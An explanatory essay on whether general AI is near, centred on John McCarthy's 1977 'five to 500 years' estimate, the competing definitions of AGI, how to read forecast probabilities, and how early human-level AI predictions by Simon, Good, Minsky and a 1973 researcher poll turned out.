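# Is general artificial intelligence near? John McCarthy's 1977 answer and the present disagreement over missing breakthroughs

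## What counts as general AI, and what counts as near?

Since the first electronic computers, researchers have asked when a machine will be able to do the intellectual work that people do, about as well as people do it. In a 1977 interview John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence (AI), said he expected this human-level AI to take five to 500 years. Stuart Russell (2022), a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of one of the field's main textbooks, quoted the estimate in *If We Succeed* and held that it was still true.

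People disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near partly because they define it differently, so "AGI is here" and "AGI is decades off" can both be true of the same machines. In September 2026, after OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

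### Four names for the goal

McCarthy's own term was *human-level AI*, meaning a system that can do the intellectual tasks humans can do, about as well as they do. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, described the field's ultimate aim as programs that can "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". In a 1998 lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI so that humans do some of the work a human-level program should do itself.

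*Artificial general intelligence* is the current name for AI that performs well across the whole range of human intellectual work. According to George Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term began as a rallying cry for a few researchers who, in the lean years of the 1990s, wanted the field to go back to building thinking machines. In an interview for McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Russell called it "a little bit of a marketing term" because it implies, wrongly in his view, that everyone else in AI has lost sight of the long-term goal.

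The term AGI has come to mean very different things. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened it, some by measuring results on standard tests and others by measuring the share of economically useful work a system can do. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes an earlier interview in which Huang counted as AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

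*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition, an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, to divide general intelligence into ten equally weighted domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed. A system must get full marks in all ten to count as AGI. The definition leaves out physical skill, and it compares the system with one capable adult rather than with everyone's combined expertise.

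Russell prefers *general-purpose AI*, by which he means a system that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans, or groups of humans, can perform well. Unlike the psychologists' approach, this definition measures how quickly a system learns something new, regardless of what it can do today, and it covers what organisations such as a hospital or an engineering firm can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most definitions of AGI, partly on the ground that human cognition is not very general either, but it also favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

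In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers about *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to judge whether this is feasible, regardless of whether anyone has adopted it. This is a much higher bar than matching one educated adult, because machines must master every specialist trade and cost less than the workers. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar notion, "Replacement AI", which they distinguish from AGI because it includes physical work.

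### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a system proves new theorems at the level of a research mathematician but cannot learn a new job over several months, because it starts each day from the same state. A person who joins an insurer's claims office, by contrast, spends the first week finding out where things are. By the third month she knows which exceptions her manager allows, and by the sixth she seldom has to ask.

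The gap exists because developers fix a model's internal settings when training ends. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) notes that ChatGPT does not directly update its core settings from what users type. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, whom Scienceline interviewed, calls the missing ability by its usual name, continual learning, which means taking in new experience over time without losing what one learned before. Developers can work around the gap by giving the model a long file of notes to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a contortion that is inefficient and poorly suited to work that accumulates over days or weeks, and they compare the lack of continual learning to amnesia.

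The theorem-prover is not human-level AI in McCarthy's sense, because it cannot hold down a job, which is a goal in the world that people achieve. It also fails Russell's definition, which requires only quick learning, and it is nowhere near HLMI. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, it could score perfectly in nine of the ten domains, for 90% of the total, and still not be AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a claim of AGI fails on this standard if any part of the profile falls short.

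Yet the same system would pass other tests that people seriously propose. If it can write a lucrative app, it meets Huang's description, regardless of what it forgets afterwards. Brockman, in R&D World's account, expects an AGI that is uneven but can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer. The theorem-prover might qualify if it is judged on single tasks rather than a month's work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived years ago with the first systems that mastered language, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Musser accounts for these differences by treating generality and level of skill as separate dimensions, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the early language models were general but not very good.

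It also matters that a single system can do all of it, so a company has not built general AI if its products can do everything only in combination. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society observes that the proposed proof came from a different, unreleased model and is therefore poor evidence about Astra.

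### Why there may be no single moment

The theorem-prover is odd by human standards, and Russell thinks all AI systems on the way to generality will be odd in the same way. He contrasts a search engine, which has an excellent memory but can't plan, with a chess program, which plans very well but has no memory. Since no single number ranks the two, he concludes that there will be no one moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence".

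Machines reach the human level in different abilities at different times. They reached it early in arithmetic, and in chess in 1997, when the program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. General AI exists only once machines match people in every ability that matters. By then, machines will have been improving for decades past the human level in the abilities they matched first, helped by the speed, memory and input bandwidth of computers. A system that has just become general will therefore already be far beyond people in many respects.

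General AI will therefore arrive only when machines have the last ability on the list. If that ability is learning on the job, rapid progress in machine mathematics brings general AI no closer unless it also helps machines learn on the job.

Single scales of intelligence work tolerably for people because human abilities tend to go together. McCarthy's example is repeating a long string of digits. In children, this skill correlates with other intellectual abilities, but even the weakest computer can do it easily, and its success indicates nothing about what else it can do. This is a problem for anyone who gives machines human intelligence tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede. They publish a total score for convenience, but warn that it can hide a crippling weakness and recommend reporting the whole profile.

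Russell goes further and says that by the time systems are general, comparing them directly with humans will be meaningless. That seems too strong, because one can still compare them ability by ability. A forecaster who fixes a list of tests in advance can identify the day a system passes the last one. But that day depends on the list, so two forecasters with different lists may give different dates without disagreeing about the technology.

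### Language models, scaling and new ideas

Most of the present argument concerns *large language models*, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict the next word in a stretch of text. Developers start with random weights and feed in text, much of it from the internet. They compare each prediction with the word that follows and adjust the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the predictions become good. The model writes by producing a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and use tools such as search engines.

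Predicting words takes more than grammar. Continuing the sentence "water boils sooner on a mountain because" requires some physics, for example, and Agüera y Arcas argues that this is why a system with one narrow training task acquires broad abilities. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, is unimpressed. He says a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet first.

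*Scaling* means improving such systems by giving known methods more computing power, data and training. It appeals to companies because they can buy it. Past increases have brought fairly regular gains, and people call these patterns "scaling laws". But the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, insists in R&D World's report that they are observed trends and are not guaranteed to continue.

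An *engineering improvement* makes a known method faster, cheaper or more reliable. A *conceptual breakthrough* is a new idea that makes possible what known methods would not achieve even with more money, data or computing power. McCarthy made this distinction in a set of lecture slides, where he said that neither a thousandfold increase in computer speed nor bigger neural networks would bring human-level AI, and that the field most likely needs fundamental new ideas.

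In practice the line is blurry, because ideas and computing power can substitute for each other. Chess programs use a rule called alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. In favourable cases, a program using it can examine a thousand positions instead of a million, so the rule helps as much as a computer a thousand times faster would. Computing power can also make up for a missing idea. McCarthy thought that whenever a machine needs vast computation to equal a person, its designers have failed to understand some mechanism, and he cited Deep Blue, which did many millions of times as much computation as a human player. He may well have been right about the missing mechanism, but Deep Blue still won, so a gap in understanding does not by itself prove that a machine must wait for the idea. Much of the dispute between scaling's supporters and critics is about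 how often brute force can fill such gaps.

### How to read a date

A careful forecast of general AI gives the probability that it will arrive by each year. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Her *median* is 2045, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, though arrival in 2035 or 2070 would not surprise her. Her *range*, from the 10% year to the 90% year, is 2030 to 2100. A second forecaster might have the same median but give only 1% by 2030 and 99% by 2060. Newspapers would report that the two agree, but the first gives ten times the chance of arrival by 2030, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for the next few years.

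This is also the most useful way to interpret "near", which has no technical meaning. A 10% chance within four years may be near for a government that would need a decade to prepare, but remote for an investor who wants her money back within a year. McCarthy gave no probabilities for his range of five to 500 years, so we cannot tell how likely he thought either end was.

Surveys measure these curves in two ways. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked some people how probable human-level machines would be in 10, 20 or 50 years, and asked others in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It then merged several hundred curves into one, and the merged forecast varied somewhat with the method of merging. A group's "median forecast" can therefore mean either the middle person's answer or the year when the combined curve reaches 50%.

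The conditions attached to a forecast matter at least as much. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues without disruption; other forecasts hold only if nobody deliberately slows progress. A forecaster who expects a war or a moratorium can give an early date under such a condition and still expect a later one. Some medians are conditional on general AI arriving before a cut-off date. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that it arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median of 2060. Her unconditional probability of arrival by 2060 is half of 70%, or 35%. Her unconditional median is later, in the year when her conditional probability reaches about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.70 is roughly one half.

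Any such curve depends on three separate judgements. The first is which abilities present systems lack, and whether extending current methods will supply them or someone must have a new idea. The second is how long it will take to find that idea, which McCarthy thought nobody could predict. The third is how long it will take to turn the idea into a working system. In the McKinsey interview, Russell recalls that a group at AT&T in the 1990s developed convolutional neural networks, now a basic tool for analysing images, while trying to read handwritten digits for the post office and the banks. The networks worked on digits then, but they became the standard method for recognising ordinary photographs only in the 2010s, when researchers had much faster chips and millions of labelled pictures to train on.

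## What did John McCarthy answer in 1977?

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and one of the founders of AI. Nilsson (2007), in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, asked him where the field's name came from. McCarthy replied that he had needed a title for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College and "had to call it something". He later invented LISP, for many years the favourite programming language of AI researchers, and was the first to propose time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once. Markoff (2011), in his New York Times obituary, credited him with helping to design the foundations of internet computing. In 1962 McCarthy moved to Stanford, where he set up an AI laboratory with money from ARPA (now DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency.

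McCarthy began as an optimist. He had thought that a group of smart people could make substantial progress at Dartmouth in one summer, and he admitted to Nilsson that this was "very much over optimistic". Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 that decade had passed, and McCarthy was giving reporters a very different answer.

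### The remark and where it comes from

In the version Russell quotes, McCarthy said, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project." He added that the Einsteins had to come first and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years".

The Einsteins stand for discoveries, and the Manhattan Project stands for money and organisation. The Manhattan Project was the enormous American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It began after physicists had discovered that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy, so its directors knew what they were trying to build. In 1930, before that discovery, a government with the same money would not have known what to build. McCarthy thought AI was still at that earlier stage. Judging by his fractions, he expected the engineering to be the smaller part of the job, about a third of what the bomb took.

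The public was hearing bolder claims at the time. A Stanford press release from November 1977 (Blakeslee, 1977) described Quasar Industries, a New Jersey company that was touring shopping centres with a model android. Quasar said that within two years it would be making and selling truly intelligent robots for $4,000 each. The AI experts in Blakeslee's account all called the claims fraudulent.

Russell takes the remark from Israel Shenker's article "Brainy Robots in Our Future, Experts Think", which the *Detroit Free Press* printed on 30 September 1977. Web searches turn up neither the article nor a syndicated original, so for now the wording depends on Russell's transcription. A newspaper archive may well hold the article, and anyone with access could look it up by the date and headline.

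A longer version also circulates. In BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, which dates the remark to 1978, McCarthy asks for two Maxwells and five Faradays besides the 1.7 Einsteins, and for 0.3 of the Manhattan Project's funding. In a December 2009 New York Times report on a reunion at his old laboratory, the list and year are the same, but McCarthy *writes* that human-level AI "might require" these things. Michael Faraday discovered much of electromagnetism by experiment and James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations, so in this version McCarthy asks for many more discoverers, including experimenters. Neither account identifies where he said or wrote it, or includes the range of years.

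There is therefore less evidence for the longer version than for the one from 1977. Both include the figures 1.7 and 0.3, and McCarthy most likely told the same joke more than once with variations. He had been giving much the same estimate since at least 1972, and he went on working towards human-level AI for decades. That makes it hard to accept BBVA OpenMind's reading of the line as a resigned admission, near the end of his research career, that he was giving up on his original idea of AI.

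### The same answer for 35 years

Among the surviving papers, the range of five to 500 years first appears in notes that McCarthy filed at Stanford on 30 December 1972. He wrote them to justify continued defence funding for AI research and for his own laboratory. Unlike the newspaper remark, they include his reasons.

McCarthy wrote that nobody could say how far away human-level intelligence was, because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. The field clearly needed one major stroke of genius, and possibly several. After that, the rest might take only a few years, or it might require many discoveries made one after another. He therefore thought the estimate could be no narrower than five to 500 years.

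On this account, the range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many discoveries are missing. If a field makes one discovery of the necessary size every 25 years, it will need about 25 years, plus a little more for the engineering, if one is missing, and 500 years if twenty are. Faster engineering would hardly change either figure. To narrow the range, researchers would have to find out what the problems are. McCarthy saw this as the field's basic task, which was to identify the mechanisms of intelligence, study them and program them. He also pointed out that machines already did much better than people at any task that needed only mechanisms researchers understood.

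McCarthy also warned in the notes against reading the vague estimate as an admission of failure. He insisted that understanding had advanced and would continue to, and he compared AI to physics, chemistry and mathematics, which nobody expects to be finished by a given year.

Less than five months later he wrote a memorandum for a meeting about AI research, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). In it he was certain that machines would eventually do any intellectual task humans can do. He relied on the general principle that intelligence is a mechanism and that people can understand any mechanism and put it on a computer. He admitted that the evidence had barely changed in twenty years. But nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a particular time. He compared the difficulty of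 the problem to that of writing the DNA for a new animal with chosen properties that would breed true.

In the same memorandum he applied this distinction to computer vision. He considered vision as good as a human's or another primate's a research problem, which nobody could promise that a programme would solve. Vision good enough to be useful in a factory, a car or a weapon was, he thought, probably "within development range", meaning that a sponsor who paid for it in 1973 could reasonably expect to get it.

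McCarthy was just as wary of dates in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his response to a hostile report on the field that the British hydrodynamicist James Lighthill had written for the main funder of British university science. Lighthill was disappointed that chess programs had only reached the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy replied that he had a £250 bet on their doing better by 1978, and that he would be disappointed to lose it but not extremely surprised. He thought master-level play probably had to wait for a way to put general patterns of play into programs, and he did not see how anyone could set a date for that. He also complained about colleagues who had invented general problem-solving schemes and then published predictions of what computers would achieve and when. He wrote that the predictions would have come true if the schemes had been right, but "regrettably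 they were mistaken".

McCarthy had not changed his mind by March 2004. In a lecture that month, he asked on a slide when human-level AI would arrive and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" (McCarthy, 2004). On his slides he also gave a one-word reply, "No," to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that progress in AI followed a regular curve, as progress in computer chips did.

He said the same in two places in 2007. In the interview with Nilsson that September, he called human-level AI "quite likely to be a long term proposition", because it required new ideas and nobody knows when someone will have one. He had read the AI chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and found mostly references to demonstrations, with no sufficient basis for the optimism. He allowed that success might still come soon, but said it would not be due to Kurzweil. Two months later, McCarthy (2007) revised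 a set of questions and answers for the general public, leaving out the numbers. He wrote that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that the date therefore could not be predicted.

### What he thought was missing

McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas about common sense, which he saw as the central difficulty. A scientist calculating a comet's path decides beforehand what to take into account. She includes gravity and usually leaves out the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to write a new theory. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy called this a bounded situation and thought that nearly all AI programs worked only in such situations. In ordinary life nobody lists the relevant facts in advance, so a human-level machine would have to decide for itself what mattered.

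His favourite illustration came from a physics journal, which had discussed how to mark answers to an exam question. The question asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected method is to read the air pressure at the bottom and at the top. Suppose the mercury stands three millimetres lower on the roof. Mercury is about 11,000 times as dense as air, so three millimetres of mercury balance about 33 metres of air, which is the height of the building.

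But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall. A fall of 2.6 seconds gives a height of ½ × 9.8 × 2.6², again about 33 metres. She could stand the barometer upright in the sun and compare its shadow with the building's, or lower it from the roof on a string and measure the string. She could ignore the barometer, count eleven storeys and allow ten feet for each. Or she could offer the barometer to the janitor if he tells her the building's height.

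A program that contains only the pressure formula can give the expected answer, but it can't come up with the janitor method or judge whether a student who did deserves any marks. For that, it would need the facts that janitors tend to know about their buildings and that people can trade objects for information. A programmer could add those two facts, but another student would come up with another method, and McCarthy's point was that the list has no end. Even the law of falling bodies is useless here unless the program also contains the facts that buildings have roofs and that people can stand on them.

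Several of the other abilities he thought were missing follow from this one. A machine that can't have all the relevant facts must be able to reach conclusions and take them back later. Ordinary mathematical logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. But people do reason this way. For example, someone who hears that a neighbour keeps a bird will assume it can fly, and will drop the assumption on learning that it is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic*.

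McCarthy invented a way to do this within mathematics, which he called circumscription. In his example, the machine has three rules: things normally do not fly, birds are an exception and normally do, and penguins are an exception among birds and normally do not. The machine assumes there are no more exceptions than the rules require, so it concludes that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. If someone adds a rule that ostriches do not fly either, the machine replaces that conclusion with one that also excludes ostriches, and nobody has to rewrite the earlier rules.

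McCarthy had hoped that a simple theory of exceptions like this would be enough for common-sense reasoning about actions. He wrote that it "didn't work out" when he tried it, though he still expected some single mechanism to work. Part of the trouble is that the exceptions are so numerous and obvious that nobody mentions them. For example, he observed that air travellers must wear clothes, but no travel agent tells a customer to get dressed.

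He also wanted machines to take in a new fact without a person redesigning them, which he called *elaboration tolerance*. He tested the idea on an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program can solve this by tracking how many missionaries and cannibals are on the near bank and where the boat is. McCarthy then changed the story. In one version, the smallest missionary must not be alone with the largest cannibal. In another, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ and can walk on water. A person can take in either change in a moment, but a programmer has to write a new program, because the old one only counts missionaries and can't tell one from another.

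The list also included inferring reality from appearance. A camera produces a flat picture, but the world consists of solid objects with backs and insides. McCarthy told Nilsson that much early work on computer vision only sorted pictures into classes, for example by distinguishing letters of the alphabet. A robot that has to pick up an object needs to know its location and shape as well as its label.

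He had the same complaint about the machine learning of 2007, as far as he knew it. The programs mostly learned to tell one class of things from another, and he did not believe any of them would learn from experience what a secret is. His example, from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, was two people planning a birthday present for a third. They shouldn't discuss it in front of her or leave it where she might find it. A child works this out from the idea of a surprise. McCarthy knew of no published attempt to state the necessary facts in logic.

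The last item is self-awareness, which he meant in a fairly modest, practical sense. A machine should be able to observe its own reasoning, judge whether it is using its thinking time well and know what it doesn't know. A program planning a journey, for example, has to recognise that it will never discover a flight by thinking harder and should ask a travel agent. A machine should also be able to revise its own concepts when experience shows they are wrong, without waiting for a person to do it.

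McCarthy spent his career trying to express common sense in logic, and this list, which begins with common sense and non-monotonic reasoning, looks a lot like his own research programme. He maintained that the requirements were the same for any machine, whether it used logic or imitated the brain. That is fair for most of them, since any human-level system would have to cope with the janitor somehow, but it doesn't follow that each item needs its own breakthrough. McCarthy told his audience in 2004 that his ideas were "most likely" not enough. When Nilsson asked how many areas of common sense researchers would have to formalise before they made progress on the general problem, McCarthy said 20, then added that someone looking at the first ten might see that there were really only three. He didn't know how many ideas were missing in 1972, and he still didn't know in 2007.

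### Computers, neural networks and money

If the missing ingredient is an idea, faster machines should not help much. McCarthy went further, writing in 2007 that, in his opinion, the computers of 30 years before had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Thirty years before was 1977, the year of his interview with Shenker. He acknowledged that some people thought much faster computers were necessary too. He had been more cautious in an early statement quoted by BBVA OpenMind, where he conceded that computers might lack the speed and memory for the brain's more complex functions, but held that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs.

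Nobody has written a human-level program for a computer of 1977, so the claim remains untested. Chess came close to providing a test. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that master-level play would take more than improving the existing methods of searching through possible moves. A program would have to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas, and it would probably have to break a position into parts and combine the results. He was wrong about what winning required, and by 2007 he acknowledged that programs played at grandmaster level without most of these abilities, by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He thought this a scientific disappointment, and compared it to geneticists abandoning their research to breed fruit flies for racing.

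In the 2004 slides, McCarthy dismissed the idea that bigger neural networks would be enough, and he was equally doubtful that size would be enough for Cyc, a project to type a vast number of common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Cyc belonged to his own school, which makes his doubts more credible. He told Nilsson that when he asked Cyc to arrange a dinner, it came up with a table and silverware but failed to work out that the guests could share one table while each needed a set of silverware.

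In the same slides, McCarthy wrote that the biological approach, with neural nets as the example, "should work eventually", although the people pursuing it would have to "take a more general approach". In his 2007 article, he compared the study of the brain and the study of the world's problems to two runners in a race. He expected both to finish, but wrote that "both racers seem to be walking". He also expected the old idea of a child machine, which would learn by reading and from experience, to work one day, but the programs of the time didn't understand language well enough to learn much from books.

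McCarthy makes another concession in the slides, which weakens the rule that ideas must come before money more than the previous one. If researchers reach human-level AI through logic, he wrote, they will have understood how to represent the information a machine needs to achieve its goals. A system that learns or evolves might get there "without the understanding". In that case, the Einsteins would only have to find a good enough learning method, without discovering the mechanisms of intelligence, and most of the remaining work might then just require a great deal of money. He evidently thought in 2004 that no existing method was good enough, but he gave no argument that a suitable one would be especially hard to find.

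### A forecast, a joke or a refusal?

The newspaper version is obviously partly a joke, since there is no such thing as 1.7 Einsteins and a range whose top is a hundred times its bottom is of little use for predicting a date. But McCarthy must also have been partly serious, because he had written the same numbers in earnest five years earlier, in a document meant to help persuade the government to fund his laboratory.

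It is also a poor forecast. McCarthy gave no probabilities and never changed the range. The five years he gave in 1972 ran out in 1977, when he repeated the estimate, and the next five ran out in 1982. Someone tracking the approach of an event would have changed at least one of the numbers in three decades. Although phrased as a forecast, his answer is best read as declining to name a date, since he said himself in 1972 that no definite answer was possible.

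Although McCarthy refused to give a date, he ruled out "never" because he was sure that intelligence is a mechanism. He thought that even a stroke of genius would leave a few years of work, which was enough to rule out Quasar's androids. He also told sponsors what to fund first.

McCarthy had a laboratory to support when he gave that last piece of advice, so his sponsors had reason to be suspicious of it. A funding agency could hope for results in "five years", while an upper limit of "500" meant that nobody could accuse the researcher of missing a deadline. Comparing AI with physics supports open-ended funding. Even "Einsteins first" suits a university professor, since it favours paying clever people to think over paying contractors to build.

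McCarthy's other statements make it unlikely that he shaped his estimate to attract funding. He opened his memorandum of May 1973 by stating his intention to describe the science "independent of the problem of support". A clever applicant might write the same, and McCarthy did expect ARPA to take the document into account, but he also wrote that progress in theory had been "disappointingly slow" and that much of the current work was misdirected, which would be unusual in a grant request. In his reply to Lighthill, when British funding was in question, he accused his own field of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do a new trick and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. Nils Nilsson, who also wrote a memoir of McCarthy for the National Academy of Sciences, remembered him as always modest about the field's progress.

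The statements of 2004 and 2007 are even better evidence. McCarthy was 76 when he gave the 2004 lecture, and an 80-year-old retired professor when he spoke to Nilsson. He no longer had to persuade ARPA of anything, and a bolder prediction would have got him more attention. The lecture's last slide before the references lists open problems. It ends with a warning that the work will be hard and a call for a clever, well-informed young person who is "independent of the fashions in AI".

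## How did earlier predictions of human-level AI turn out?

When McCarthy gave his range of five to 500 years in 1977, the dates some of his colleagues had predicted had already passed. McCarthy's own date had passed too, if Moravec was right that the Stanford project began in 1963 with a ten-year goal. Muehlhauser (2016), whose review for Coefficient Giving cites Moravec, checked the original sources for many early predictions. He concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what some of the most quoted predictions claimed.

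### Hopes and dates from 1955 to 1970

In 1955, McCarthy wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wanted ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if it worked together for a summer.

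The proposal gave no date for human-level AI, and an advance on just one problem would have been enough to fulfil it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh still call it very wrong in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), because all the tasks turned out to be much harder than the organisers implied.

Armstrong and colleagues also argue that an impartial observer in 1955 should have trusted the proposal more than any other estimate. Rochester had designed an IBM computer, Shannon had founded information theory, and their plan divided the problem sensibly. Computers could already do calculations that only highly trained people could do, so it seemed natural that understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, would be easier, but it turned out to be far harder. The hardware might have made the organisers doubtful. Rochester's IBM 701 had about nine kilobytes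 of memory, and expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion" and would write music that critics found beautiful. He and Allen Newell published the talk the next year. The chess prediction came true after forty years, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The music prediction is harder to judge, because Simon did not say how many critics had to agree.

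In the same talk, Simon made the much larger claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. This comes close to predicting human-level AI, but he never said when it would happen, so nobody can say what year the prediction failed. Many of his colleagues would have thought the date he gave for chess informative enough, because they believed that explaining great chess would explain the core of human thought. Deep Blue refuted that belief by winning at chess while being unable to do anything else.

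In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because he went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But even if machines could do every job better, people would have a comparative advantage where the machines' lead was smallest, and firms might still employ them there. Simon may therefore have meant what he wrote, in which case his prediction had failed by 1980.

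I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, gave a more careful estimate. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

Three years later Good suggested 1978. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but only the last million to produce the human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine equal to a baby to cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. By 1970 he was predicting an *ultraintelligent machine*, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, for about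 1994, give or take ten years. That range ended in 2004. Between 1959 and 1970 his expected wait grew from 20 years to 24, although the later goal was also more demanding.

Minsky was just as hopeful. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". McCarthy was still complaining about slow progress in 1998, about a generation later.

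Marvin Minsky probably never made his most famous prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". The reporter, Brad Darrach, was unreliable. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

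Minsky later said that in those days he had shared McCarthy's view, which he remembered as "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no evidence of Minsky citing that view before 1981, so what Minsky expected in 1970 is uncertain. His 1967 statement is enough to count him among the optimists.

### What other researchers expected

Most early publications on AI gave no date for human-level AI, so a list of predicted dates represents only the people who chose to give one. Shannon, who had helped to write the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 he had suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer in which, much as in a modern neural network, no single component does an easily described job.

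Shannon was speaking at a panel discussion where McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade a sceptic, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computers was "almost completely false", but did not change his mind. Minsky then offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

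The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, reported by Michie (1973) in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. They estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show adult human-level intelligence. The poll is the earliest of the 19 surveys on the subject that *Forecasting AI Progress* counts.

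*Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts of human-level AI, leaves open whether Donald Michie ran the poll himself. The historian Rosamund Powell has since found evidence that he did. Her *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023) reports that Michie tried out the same questionnaire in June 1972 at a small meeting on Lake Como, which McCarthy attended, and then sent it to the 67.

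The respondents had few answers to choose from, apparently five, starting at five years. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, reads the middle answer as 50 years, which means that almost three quarters chose 50 years or more and the median was 50 years, or 2022. She admits that someone who expected 35 years may have had to round up. If we instead spread the middle group's answers evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median falls to about 42 years, or 2014, which is still decades later than the dates Good was giving.

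The poll therefore makes it hard to believe that early researchers were uniformly overconfident. Grace notes that its median prediction was further off than in almost all surveys of the next four decades, whose medians were 30 to 40 years away. When she wrote in 2015, only the 27% had clearly been wrong. By McCarthy's standard, the middle group was wrong too once its time ran out in 2022, but nobody has yet proved the 42% wrong.

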